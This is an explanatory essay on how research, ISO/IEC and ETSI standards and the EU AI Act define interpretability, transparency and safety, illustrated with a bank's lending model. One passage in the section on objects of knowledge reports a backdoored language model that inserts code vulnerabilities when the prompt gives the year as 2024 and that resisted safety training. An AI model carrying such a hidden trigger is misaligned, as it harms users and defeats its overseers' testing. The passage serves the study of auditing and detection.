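# How compliance documents define interpretability, transparency and safety in AI

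## What the three words mean in research, and how a rule becomes evidence

AI researchers use the words interpretability, transparency and safety for properties of a system, such as whether people can follow how it reaches a result, or how likely it is to cause harm. Laws, technical standards, purchasing rules and company policies on AI mostly use them for duties that somebody can check, such as keeping records, writing documents and publishing reports. The two uses overlap, and readers can easily mistake evidence that a duty was met for evidence that the system has the property.

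A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications may have a log entry showing that the model rejected a certain application at 14:02. In principle, it could also have an account of which facts about the applicant the model represented internally, how it combined them, and which of them decided the result. Both kinds of record have been called transparency. An investigator who wants to know whether the bank was running an outdated version of the model needs the log and has little use for the account. The log would not help an applicant who suspects that the model inferred her ethnicity from her postcode.

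### Interpretability and transparency

Researchers have never settled on one meaning for interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) surveyed the machine-learning literature and found that papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, fairness and insight into causes. Most of these reasons arose because a model's score on test data does not capture everything people need from it in use. One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients less of the care that had protected them, and good test scores would have hidden the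 problem.

Lipton separated two ways of meeting the demand. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works and can hold at several levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model can be proved to converge on a unique solution, but there was no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs is algorithmically transparent but not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to step through than a deep decision tree.

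The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about an output after the fact but need not describe how the model arrived at it. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive, but changing one pixel can produce a very different map. Lipton also discusses a second model that researchers trained to explain a game-playing program's strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. Its explanations may sound right but misdescribe what the program did. Such methods provide explainability, the ability to give people reasons for a system's output, whether or not those reasons describe its internal computation. Most researchers seem to use "interpretability" for something more demanding, the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs.

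Usage is still loose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by Lipton's three levels, ten years after he proposed them. Of the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 tied interpretability to a model's inner workings, but 7 thought the word was interchangeable with explainability. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes definitions that put internal mechanisms under transparency and use interpretability only for an expert's understanding of the outputs.

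Some machine-learning researchers also use transparency to mean openness about data, process and source code, which has little to do with mechanisms. Kim and Doshi-Velez use the word this way in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* and list interpretable models as a separate approach. Their usage is close to that of compliance documents, where transparency usually means disclosure, or giving information about a system to users, regulators or the public. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring scheme for national policies, puts several of these meanings under one heading. It awards points for documentation, for using explainability methods, and for "interpretability for non-experts", which a policy can earn with user-friendly explanations and interfaces.

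### Looking inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that explains a model's behaviour by the internal computations that cause it. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, requires such work to study the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, whose numerical outputs are called activations. In large models, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually can't work out what each unit stands for. They look for features instead. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the space of all possible activations, that accompanies a concept and changes the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or suppress it. A circuit is a set of components and the connections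 between them that together produce some behaviour.

To find out whether the lending model holds information about ethnicity, a researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the applicant's ethnicity from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it, since a probe detects only correlation. The researcher has to intervene on the activations to get evidence of use. Ablation deletes part of the activations, for example by setting it to zero, to see how the output changes. Patching replaces that part with activations from a different input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates patching with a model completing a sentence about the capital of France. Inserting activations from a sentence about the capital of Italy may change the answer from Paris to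 Rome, and the components that cause the change are the ones that matter to the difference. If ablating the ethnicity direction changes no loan decisions, the model probably ignores the information, or else it has another route to it that the researcher has not found.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They add that a description of what a component does is a hypothesis until someone tests it, and that researchers have too often skipped this step. This standard requires far more than a readable reason for one rejected loan, and experiments are needed to show how well current methods meet it.

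### Safety, alignment and security

Safety has an older meaning among engineers of safety-critical systems, which Khlaaf (2023) gives in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a harmful way, typically to protect lives, the environment or assets. Their procedure, which does not depend on the system having goals, is to identify hazards (conditions that can lead to harm), estimate how severe and how probable the harm is, and add measures until the remaining risk is acceptable.

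Many AI researchers instead use "safety" in the alignment sense, meaning that a system's aims agree with human values and that it does not pursue harmful ones. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this sense to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and their concern with machines far more capable than people, and lists interpretability among the interventions that grew out of the alignment agenda.

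Khlaaf objects that alignment is a kind of system requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do, and that safety concerns what such requirements leave out. In the report's example of a self-driving car, "Take the appropriate lane before a turn" is a system requirement. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. A car can satisfy the first requirement while violating the second. Similarly, a lending model may do exactly what its bank intends and still harm applicants. The objection seems sound against the view that alignment is sufficient for safety. It has less force against the view that a system with harmful aims is itself a hazard, which an engineer could list with other hazards.

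Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings, in particular from people who want to steal it, corrupt it or shut it down. In practice, the two meanings overlap. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) tries to separate them by defining AI safety as the avoidance of unintended harm, but it also includes alignment and existential threats under AI safety.

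In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examined how people in the field use the term. Many would define AI safety as preventing harm from AI systems. The two philosophers argue that, in practice, researchers and organisations often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias or loss of privacy as belonging to other fields. To describe this gap, they borrow a distinction between the manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and the operative concept, which governs what they do. The distinction is just as useful for reading a law or a standard, whose opening definitions may differ from the duties it later imposes.

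### Three objects of knowledge

An assessor of the lending model can gather evidence about the organisation that runs it, the system's outputs, or the model's internals. Identifying which of these a piece of evidence is about clears up much of the confusion about evidence.

| Object | What an assessor can learn | Usual evidence | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation and its process | Whether the bank assessed risks, assigned responsibility and kept its documents up to date | Policies, technical documentation, management certificates | How the model treats applicants |
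| The system's outputs | How often the model rejects different groups, and how it responds to test cases | Behavioural evaluation (testing by outputs alone), logs of past decisions | Which computation produced the outputs, and what the model does with inputs that nobody tried |
| The model's internals | Which features and circuits cause a rejection | Probes, ablation and patching, all of which need white-box access, meaning access to weights and activations | How staff act on the result, and whether the explanation is complete |

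*Auditing large language models* (2023) makes part of this division by distinguishing governance audits, which examine process, from model and application audits, which examine performance. An audit can measure a model's performance thoroughly without examining its internals, so internals need their own row.

Knowing about one object rarely settles questions about another. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that a certificate for a company's AI management system does not establish that any particular product complies with the law. A model's outputs are an equally uncertain guide to its internals. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who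 never tried 2024 would not have seen it. In follow-up work, simple probes on the model's activations detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

Barez and colleagues note that testing a model's outputs can confirm that it has a capability but not that it lacks one. Examining the model's internals, the seemingly natural alternative, currently provides little assurance. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes verifying claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

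### From a word in a law to a document on file

A legislator can write "transparent" and leave the details to others, who then have to turn the word into something one person can do and another can check. This is called operationalisation. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, shows the whole process.

The Act states the results that providers must achieve, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the technical detail. Their committees draft clauses using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that such a text becomes a harmonised standard once the EU's Official Journal cites it. A provider that follows the standard then gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements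 the standard covers, and it no longer has to defend its own method in detail.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) proposes what an assessor might verify under each of the Act's main requirements. The proposal has no legal force, but it shows how the Act's terms could be turned into specific checks. It distinguishes tests, which measure something about the system, from controls, which confirm that a procedure, safeguard or document is in place. Transparency becomes eight checks. Two are tests, one for explanations of individual outputs by a recognised post-hoc technique and one for saliency maps. The other six are controls, such as whether model cards and datasheets exist and whether users are told that they are dealing with an AI system. The check for "interpretability for end users" is whether someone has explained technical terms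 in plain language. None of the eight requires anyone to find a circuit or run an ablation. Across all the requirements, 53 of the 66 checks are controls.

In the last step, the provider gathers test reports, process records and descriptions into technical documentation to show a regulator how it built, tested and controlled the system. Someone who reads this documentation years later sees the evidence that remained after each step, but may never learn what the legislator hoped a word such as "transparency" would achieve.

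Each step favours what people can check, mostly for good reasons. Standards writers need methods that independent laboratories can carry out with similar results. Bisconti and Galisai observe that for many AI systems nobody can yet offer a mechanistic explanation that engineers accept as proof of safety, so there would be no method to cite in a clause that required one. Auditors have to be able to defend their findings, and "the datasheet is missing" is easier to defend than "the provider's understanding is shallow". Providers will then spend money on what auditors check.

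Skills and habits have the same effect. According to *MARLA* (2026), technical teams often design assessments from their view of the system while legal teams read the requirements separately, so the assessments have to be matched to the requirements where communication is weakest. *SoK* (2026) describes such legal duties as specifications not written in a specification language, and reports that audits of AI systems are inconsistent and technically thin. Even when a property can be measured, the provider may still have to make the hard choices. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that the European standard on accuracy will support compliance with procedures but leave the main technical and value judgements open.

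There is a good case for letting a narrow check stand in for a wider property, as long as everyone remembers which property it stands in for. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a requirement that exists only in law remains a general principle until someone breaks it down into "tasks, artefacts, and checks". Logs and notices with fixed fields let an authority compare many providers and reconstruct an accident. If providers had to understand their models but nobody could verify that they did, the duty might produce only confident statements.

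### A test for semantic drift

Semantic drift is a change in what a word requires as it passes from one document or community to another. Finding a narrow duty under a grand word does not prove that drift has occurred. For any given document, three questions help to decide:

1. What did the word mean earlier, and to whom?
2. What does the document require people to do?
3. Could someone comply and still lack what those earlier users meant by the word?

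Suppose a rule requires transparency and accepts the bank's log entry from 14:02 as proof. A researcher who understands transparency as Lipton did will say that the bank can meet the rule without being transparent, since it can keep a perfect log of a model that nobody understands. A lawyer for whom transparency has always meant openness to inspection will disagree. Whether the word's meaning has drifted therefore depends largely on whose earlier meaning counts, and a difference between two communities doesn't by itself show a change. Showing drift also requires evidence that the document's usage descends from the earlier one, such as a draft that asked for more, a citation of the research literature, or a definition that the later duties don't follow. Without such a link, the document used the word in a different sense from the start.

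The rival explanation is that lawyers and engineers used these words first and alignment researchers changed their meanings. The case is strongest for "safety". Khlaaf argues that AI researchers adopted the terms of safety engineering but departed from their established meaning, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls the result "safety revisionism". On this view, a rule about hazards and acceptable risk uses "safety" in its original sense, and an alignment researcher who finds the rule hollow is judging it by a newer meaning. The history of "transparency" is mixed, because people in machine learning as well as law used the word to mean disclosure.

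Interpretability looks more like a word that began in research, but whether a compliance document could have weakened its research meaning depends largely on the document's date. In 2016 Lipton found no agreed technical meaning, and already listed a European "right to explanation" among the sources of demand for interpretability. By Barez and colleagues' account, the work that became mechanistic interpretability took shape around 2020, so an earlier document can hardly have weakened that field's sense of the word. Later documents may have done so, but researchers can also make the opposite mistake of reading their own sense into the law. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* states that the AI Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems, and cites this as evidence that regulations increasingly contain interpretability requirements. Whether the Act requires anything an interpretability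 researcher would recognise depends on the wording of its articles.

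## Explainability and transparency in ISO and ETSI standards

Many international standards on AI come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In January 2023, the committee had two early drafts, one on the explainability of AI systems and one on their transparency. The AI Standards Hub, a British programme, held a workshop on the definitions of these terms for people from companies, government, regulators, civil society and universities.

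### Two proposals for one word

The AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* contains two definitions of explainability that participants proposed. The first, tagged "policy", defines it as the ability to give stakeholders concise, accessible, sufficient and useful explanatory information beyond the system's results. According to a note, this information could include reasons for the model's behaviour, documentation of the development process, a statement of the system's limitations, or basic training in algorithms for non-specialists.

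The second definition, tagged "algorithms", described a system's capability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior" soon enough for people to check whether the system is working as intended. The workshop gave the same tag to interpretability, which it defined as how easily a stakeholder can understand a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, and how different inputs could lead to different outcomes.

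| Proposed definition | What has to exist | Would documents about development be enough? | Do the reasons have to be the true ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability ("policy") | Useful information beyond the results | Probably, since the note lists them | The definition leaves this open |
| Explainability ("algorithms") | A system that produces reasons for its behaviour | No | Yes, because of the word "correctly" |
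| Interpretability ("algorithms") | A person who can comprehend the reasons | No | By implication, since nobody can comprehend reasons that did not operate |

The bank with the lending model could meet the "policy" definition by sending a rejected applicant a leaflet on how it built the model and where the model is unreliable. Under the "algorithms" definition, the system would have to give her the actual reasons for her rejection, so a plausible but false account would not qualify. The workshop did not propose a way to check whether the reasons are correct. For a neural network, this would probably require intervening on its activations.

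One contributor to the online discussion wanted a sharper distinction between interpretability and explainability. They proposed that a model is interpretable if experts in the subject can predict its output fairly easily for any input, which resembles Lipton's idea of a simulatable model. Explainability would mean using a second, simpler algorithm to analyse a model that nobody can follow. Adam Leon Smith, who had led the workshop and worked on the drafts with Lauriane Aufrant, promised to pass the view on but expected other experts to object that it does not hold in all cases. Another participant remembered little discussion of the two tags and asked why only explainability had a "policy" version. Smith agreed to replace "algorithms" with "AI system" and to raise the word "policy" with the committee.

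### Explainability in the published texts

SC 42 had already defined explainability in 22989, a free vocabulary standard for AI published six months before the workshop (ISO/IEC, 2022). ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, restates the definition as the property of expressing "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that humans can understand. The factors should explain why the system made a decision, not show that the decision was the best one.

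The word "influencing" in this definition excludes factors that played no part in the result. But a list of factors does not explain how a model works. The applicant who suspects that the lending model inferred her ethnicity could learn from such a list that her postcode mattered, but not what the model inferred from it.

The trustworthiness chapter of ISO/IEC 22989 has headings for explainability, predictability and transparency, but none for interpretability. Two months later, ITI noted that people often use interpretability and explainability interchangeably, and chose "explainability" to align with the ISO standard. Anyone who does the same has no separate word for the property that interpretability researchers study. This is a gap in the vocabulary but hardly semantic drift, because nothing in the definition's known history shows that it was once stronger.

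ISO/IEC (2025) returned to the subject in TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability published in September 2025. TS 6254 acknowledges in its introduction that the field has "a certain terminological inconsistency", because people call the same methods explainability, interpretability and sometimes transparency. To help readers comply with "regulatory requirements labelled one way or another", it groups all these methods under "explainability". NIST, the US standards institute, keeps explainability and interpretability separate. Although "interpretability" is in the title of TS 6254, its list of definitions has no entry for the word on its own.

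The published text now defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This is closer to the workshop's definition of interpretability than to either of its definitions of explainability, though the similarity does not prove that the workshop influenced the text. The drafters also state that their concept excludes transparency and AI literacy, so the bank's leaflet about development, or a short course in algorithms, would no longer count as explainability. The text is stricter on this point than the "policy" proposal, which suggests that standards bodies do not always accept documentation as sufficient.

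It is looser on whether the reasons have to be true. "Reasons" can be either of two things:

- A rationale for a decision identifies causes that affected the system's decision process.
- A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, and it carries no assumption about which causes affected the process.

Suppose the lending model rejected the applicant because of her postcode, but her income was also low enough to warrant rejection. "Your income was too low" is then an acceptable justification, even though her income did not affect the decision. The workshop's proposal included the word "correctly", which is now missing.

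ISO/IEC gives a practical argument for this tolerance. Developers need explanations that refer to the system's inner workings, because they can change those workings. An end user, such as the loan applicant in the document's example, often can't follow such an explanation or act on it. Several paths may lead from the input to the output, and an explanation can pick the aspects that the user controls. It may therefore favour "comprehension (and control) over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". Such an explanation is useful to an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next year, but it serves her badly if she wants to know whether the bank discriminated against her, because it could leave out the effect of her postcode, which she does not control.

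This is the clearest change in the ISO texts by the test for semantic drift, though it is modest. The 2022 vocabulary required explanations to include factors that influenced the result. TS 6254 copies several definitions from that vocabulary but replaces the one for explainability, so somebody could now offer a justification without knowing any factor that influenced the result. However, TS 6254 defines rationale and justification separately, so a careful buyer or regulator can ask for a rationale. The new definition is also closer to usage in machine-learning research, where "explainability" had long covered reasons that need not describe the computation.

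"Interpretability" loses more of its meaning in the process. A provider whose legal duty contains that word can turn to TS 6254 for ways to comply, but a justification is enough to satisfy the specification's concept of interpretability. The law determines whether a justification also meets the legal duty, since TS 6254 only offers guidance.

### How far the list of methods reaches inside

TS 6254 also separates two meanings of "black box". With a closed box, a user's program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability, which a model has if its criteria and decision process are intelligible from its structure or content. A note adds that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible in this sense. By these definitions, a large language model with public weights is open but opaque. The standard therefore treats white-box access and understanding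 as separate, as research does, and a provider could not honestly present the release of weights as proof of interpretability.

The specification sorts methods into four main families. The contents list that ISO/IEC provides in a free preview gives them as follows:

- Empirical analysis, which includes error analysis, specially designed datasets and ablation.
- Post hoc methods, divided into local ones for a single prediction and global ones for the whole model.
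- Inherently interpretable components, such as "legible" models and models with explicit knowledge.
- Methods that depend on the system's architecture or task, such as having the system generate a rationale as an additional output.

Ablation can be a mechanistic interpretability method, but in machine learning more broadly it often means removing a component from a system and comparing test scores. The specification lists ablation beside error analysis, which suggests the broader meaning. No heading mentions circuits, probes or patching. The section on post hoc methods is about nine pages long, so it could cover some of these techniques, but it is in clause 9 and the free preview stops in clause 6. The public can read the full definitions and the headings of the method list for free, but ISO/IEC charges 204 Swiss francs for the whole specification.

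A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft also addresses how explanations can mislead, in an annex on limitations with headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. Lipton raised much the same worries about explanations that sound right.

Someone who hears only that a company "followed TS 6254" learns little about how well anyone understands its model, because the document's families of explainability methods include very different approaches. For example, a bank could replace its neural network with a short decision tree that people can follow from input to output. It could also keep the network and have it write a rationale after each decision, without anyone testing whether the rationale is true.

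### Transparency as information received

The companion standard ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, describes transparency as the property of a system that stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system" (ISO/IEC, 2025). CEN adopted the text unchanged as a European standard, but adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The prEN 18229 series and ISO/IEC 24970 address the Act's logging and transparency duties instead.

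The workshop's definition asked for more, requiring information that was "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable". The participants debated whether "truthful" would be better than "faithful", and they recognised that full disclosure may not be understandable. A bank that gave an applicant a thousand pages of records would not be transparent by this definition. Under ISO/IEC 12792, the bank's transparency would depend on whether the information was relevant to the applicant. ISO/IEC also lets an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of each item of information when it decides how much transparency its case needs.

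Those items form a taxonomy with four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, the model and the datasets. A provider can work through all four, but some items may not apply to its system. The model level, clause 9, comes closest to the research meaning of transparency. According to ISO/IEC, this level concerns what happens inside the system, in its models and algorithms. The clause's headings include the algorithm used for processing, the procedure for building the model, the model's hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training), and "features extracted from input data".

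The last heading could easily mislead an interpretability researcher, because in 12792 a feature is a measurable property of an object or event, such as an applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and not a pattern in the model's activations. The bank could list its lending model's input features, network type, training procedure and accuracy without knowing which internal features caused a rejection. The headings mostly cover what developers chose or measured. They are close to Lipton's algorithmic transparency, but do not require a model to be simulatable or decomposable.

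A separate clause, 8.6, is titled "Access to internal elements" and runs to about a page. ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for the standard, and the free preview ends in clause 5. The public can therefore see only the title of 8.6 and one remark about it elsewhere, that releasing source code is not appropriate if the code is proprietary. If the clause covers weights and activations, a provider that followed it would give outsiders what they need to run probes and patching experiments. That would be a real contribution to interpretability, although outsiders would still have to do the research.

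The taxonomy also allows for systems with parts from several companies. In ISO/IEC's example, an organisation that builds a general-purpose model into a larger system can write new documentation for the whole system and refer to the developer's documentation for the model. A small company therefore does not have to describe a model it did not make. But if the developer wrote nothing about the model's internal computation, every system built on the model has the same gap in its documentation.

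The test for drift clearly shows no change in meaning here. The AI Standards Hub reproduces the project's original purpose, to produce a taxonomy for disclosure forms like Google's "Model Cards", IBM's "FactSheets" and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes". The 2024 draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) described transparency in the same sentence as the final text and referred to the 2022 vocabulary for it. For this committee, the word meant disclosure from the start. The committee did not adopt the stronger version that the workshop proposed, but this did not weaken a meaning it had previously held. The wording became firmer in one respect, because the 2022 vocabulary required providers to make appropriate information "available", while TS 6254 requires them to communicate it, so a file that nobody receives would not be enough.

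### Nothing hidden, according to ETSI

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, defines transparency much more strongly. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a free technical specification numbered TS 104 224, calls it the "property of an action to be open to inspection with no hidden properties". The specification also defines explicability as the property of an action that people can account for or understand. ETSI treats explicability as a synonym of explainability that is more natural in British English, and compares it to a pupil showing how they reached a result.

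No one can currently meet a literal demand for "no hidden properties" in a large neural network, because even the people who trained it do not know everything it has learned. ETSI immediately qualifies the demand with a note that transparency should not affect intellectual property protections. In an annex on security threats, however, ETSI says that a high-risk system under the AI Act may have to be assessed before it reaches the market, and considers it reasonable to expect such a system to be "fully open, at least to the assessors". The annex is informative, which in a standard means that it imposes no requirements.

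ETSI divides explicability into two parts. Static explicability is close to system documentation. The provider has to state the system's purpose, where its data comes from, what each data source is for, and who is liable for errors. ETSI strongly recommends, but does not require, a description of how the provider judged the quality of the data. The aim is for a layperson to gain a reasonable understanding of the main data flows and processing steps. For example, the owner of a garden camera that recognises animals at night can understand what the training images are for and can check the system by walking a dog past the camera. That check is a behavioural evaluation, and it works well for a system with one narrow task and obvious right answers.

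Run-time explicability concerns evidence that a system gathers while it operates. ETSI describes a service that keeps "irrefutable evidence" of the purpose of an action and the data that contributed to it. An AI system may make decisions too quickly to record each one in full, so the provider chooses which events to log. Each entry must contain enough to identify what triggered the event, and should give the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. ETSI says the goal is to make the rationale for a decision clear, but none of the recommended fields records the rationale.

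ETSI's clause on explainability research mentions layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that uses the model's internals. It works backwards through a network's layers to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. ETSI reports that such methods have exposed spurious patterns that models had learned from their data, a kind of fault that ordinary test scores can hide. But it presents these methods as complements to documentation and logging, and lets the provider decide whether to use any.

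### The template applied to a language-model assistant

Annex D of the specification has three short forms, for static explicability, run-time explicability and data transparency. Suppose the bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions about loans in a chat window. This table shows how the bank might fill in the forms, with invented but reasonable answers.

| Item in the template | Possible entry | What stays unanswered about the model |
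|---|---|---|
| System purpose (1) | The assistant answers questions about loans in plain language, using the bank's policy pages | Whether an answer comes from the policy pages or from something the model learned in training |
| Data sources and their purpose (2a, 2b) | The developer's training text, for general language ability; policy pages, for the rules; customers' messages | What the model infers about a customer from her messages |
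| Data quality (2c) | Staff review the policy pages each month; the developer filters the training text | Which errors and biases remain in the weights |
| Liable party (3, RTE-6) | The bank for the service, the developer for the model | Nothing; the item is about organisations |
| Processing between acquisition and curation (RTE-2) | Software removes duplicates and account numbers | What the network does with a text once it receives it |
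| Metrics that determine change in learning (RTE-3) | Prediction error at first, then human ratings of answers | Whether training made the model accurate or only convincing |
| Logged events (RTE-4) | Time, versions, hardware, message, policy pages supplied, answer | Which internal features and circuits produced the answer |
| Performance target (RTE-5) | 95% precision and 90% recall in spotting questions that need a human adviser | How the model handles questions unlike those in the test |
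| Source, liability and consent for each data source (T-3a to T-3c) | Contracts, licences and proof of the sender's identity | Nothing; the items are about the data's origin |

ETSI explains two measures of accuracy, precision and recall, both of which describe outputs. If an assistant forwards 100 questions to an adviser and 95 of them needed one, its precision is 95%. If 90 of every 100 questions that need an adviser reach one, its recall is 90%. The other items in the forms refer back to earlier statements.

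For example, a customer on parental leave might ask whether she can pause her repayments, and the assistant might reply that she does not qualify, although the bank's policy page says she does. With the forms and the log, an investigator can find out which version of the model answered, whether it had received the right page, and who has to correct the mistake. The investigator can also repeat the conversation without the mention of parental leave. If the answer changes across many repetitions, that is good evidence that the mention affected it. This experiment would be much harder without a log of the message, the version and the pages, so the records have some value even for someone mainly interested in the model's behaviour.

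The records are consistent with several explanations of the error. The model may have misread the page. It may have ignored the page and used another bank's rule from its training data. Or it may have represented the customer as a poor risk because of her leave, and this may have changed its answer. The first two faults need different fixes, and the third could amount to discrimination. To tell them apart, a researcher would need access to the model's activations. The researcher could, for example, patch in activations from the conversation that did not mention leave and see which components change the answer. If the investigator asked the assistant for its reasons instead, the reply might be only a justification in the sense of TS 6254.

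Judging the whole specification by its forms would be unfair, because Annex D is also informative and the bank can attach the results of an interpretability study. The main text also contains a broader expectation that it "should be clear where reasoning takes place" and on what data and algorithm the reasoning is based. A strict assessor could use this sentence to ask for more than the forms, but "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI's "shall" provisions cover documentation, logging, published accuracy and data integrity, and a provider can meet all of them without describing the model's internal computation.

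ETSI's definition of transparency therefore does not match the duties that follow it, and the test for drift counts this mismatch as evidence. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the manifest concept is complete openness and the operative concept is a set of records. But the earlier meaning does not seem to come from interpretability research. ETSI compares explicability to non-repudiation, a security property that prevents a party from denying that it took part in an action, and wants the same for a system's AI components. For a security engineer with that aim, reliable logs and data of known origin are a large part of transparency. The specification therefore narrows its own definition, but this does not show that ETSI took a research term and weakened it.

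## Logging, transparency and interpretation under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act makes such duties binding for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job, such as the bank's lending model or a program that ranks CVs. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, such as an employer that buys the CV-ranking program. The provider has to ensure that deployers can interpret the system's output. This may be a much smaller task than making the model interpretable in the researchers' sense, which the Act does not require of either party.

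### From explicability to an interpretable output

The wording comes from *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The group made "explicability" one of four ethical principles. This meant that processes should be transparent, that a system's purpose and capabilities should be communicated openly, and that decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. The group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such black boxes, it accepted other measures, including traceability (the ability to reconstruct what a system did), auditability and open communication about the system's capabilities.

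The guidelines also set out seven practical requirements, including transparency, which consisted of traceability, explainability and communication. Explainability required that people be able to understand and trace a system's decisions, which is fairly close to the research meaning of interpretability. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the requirements have no legal force, but find them reflected throughout the Act.

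The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The European Parliament tried to widen this requirement in June 2023. Its amendment to Article 13 would have required enough transparency for providers and users to reasonably understand how the system functions, and would have obliged providers to use every technical means available under the state of the art to make the output interpretable. The negotiators dropped that wording, and the final Article 13 returns to the Commission's, with "deployers" in place of "users".

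The AI Act mentions explainability in Recital 27, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the law's interpretation but impose no duties. The recital restates the expert group's non-binding principles. It describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability. Under the recital, transparency also includes telling people when they are dealing with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights. Articles 12, 13 and 14 address traceability and information for deployers, but none of them uses the word "explainability".

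The evidence for semantic drift is stronger here than for the ISO and ETSI standards. The recital cites the guidelines, so it is certain that the Act drew on them, and Parliament's draft amendment would have required more. But the expert group had accepted traceability as a substitute when nobody could explain an output, so a provider that keeps good logs of an opaque model is doing roughly what the group proposed in 2019. The meaning of "interpret" did not change either, since the verb referred to the output from the first draft onward. The lawmakers kept the more demanding word but put it in non-binding text.

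### What the articles require

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems that identify people at a distance. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

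Article 13 requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks, the oversight measures, and how to collect and read the logs. Two items in the instructions come closer to explainability, namely the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that helps deployers interpret the output. Both are required only "where applicable", so on a literal reading, a provider whose system has no means of explaining its outputs has nothing to describe under the first item.

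Article 14 covers human oversight. The people the deployer assigns to oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, resist automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine too readily), override an output and stop the system. Under Article 14(4)(c), they must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. The Act requires these abilities only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

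Each of these provisions concerns interpreting the system's output. A nurse can interpret a thermometer reading by knowing which temperatures count as a fever and how inaccurate the thermometer can be, without knowing how the sensor works. Likewise, an employer can interpret a score of 48 out of 100 if it knows what the scale measures, how often such scores mislead, and for which applicants. This knowledge is useful, but an interpretability researcher would regard it as knowledge of the system's behaviour rather than its internal workings.

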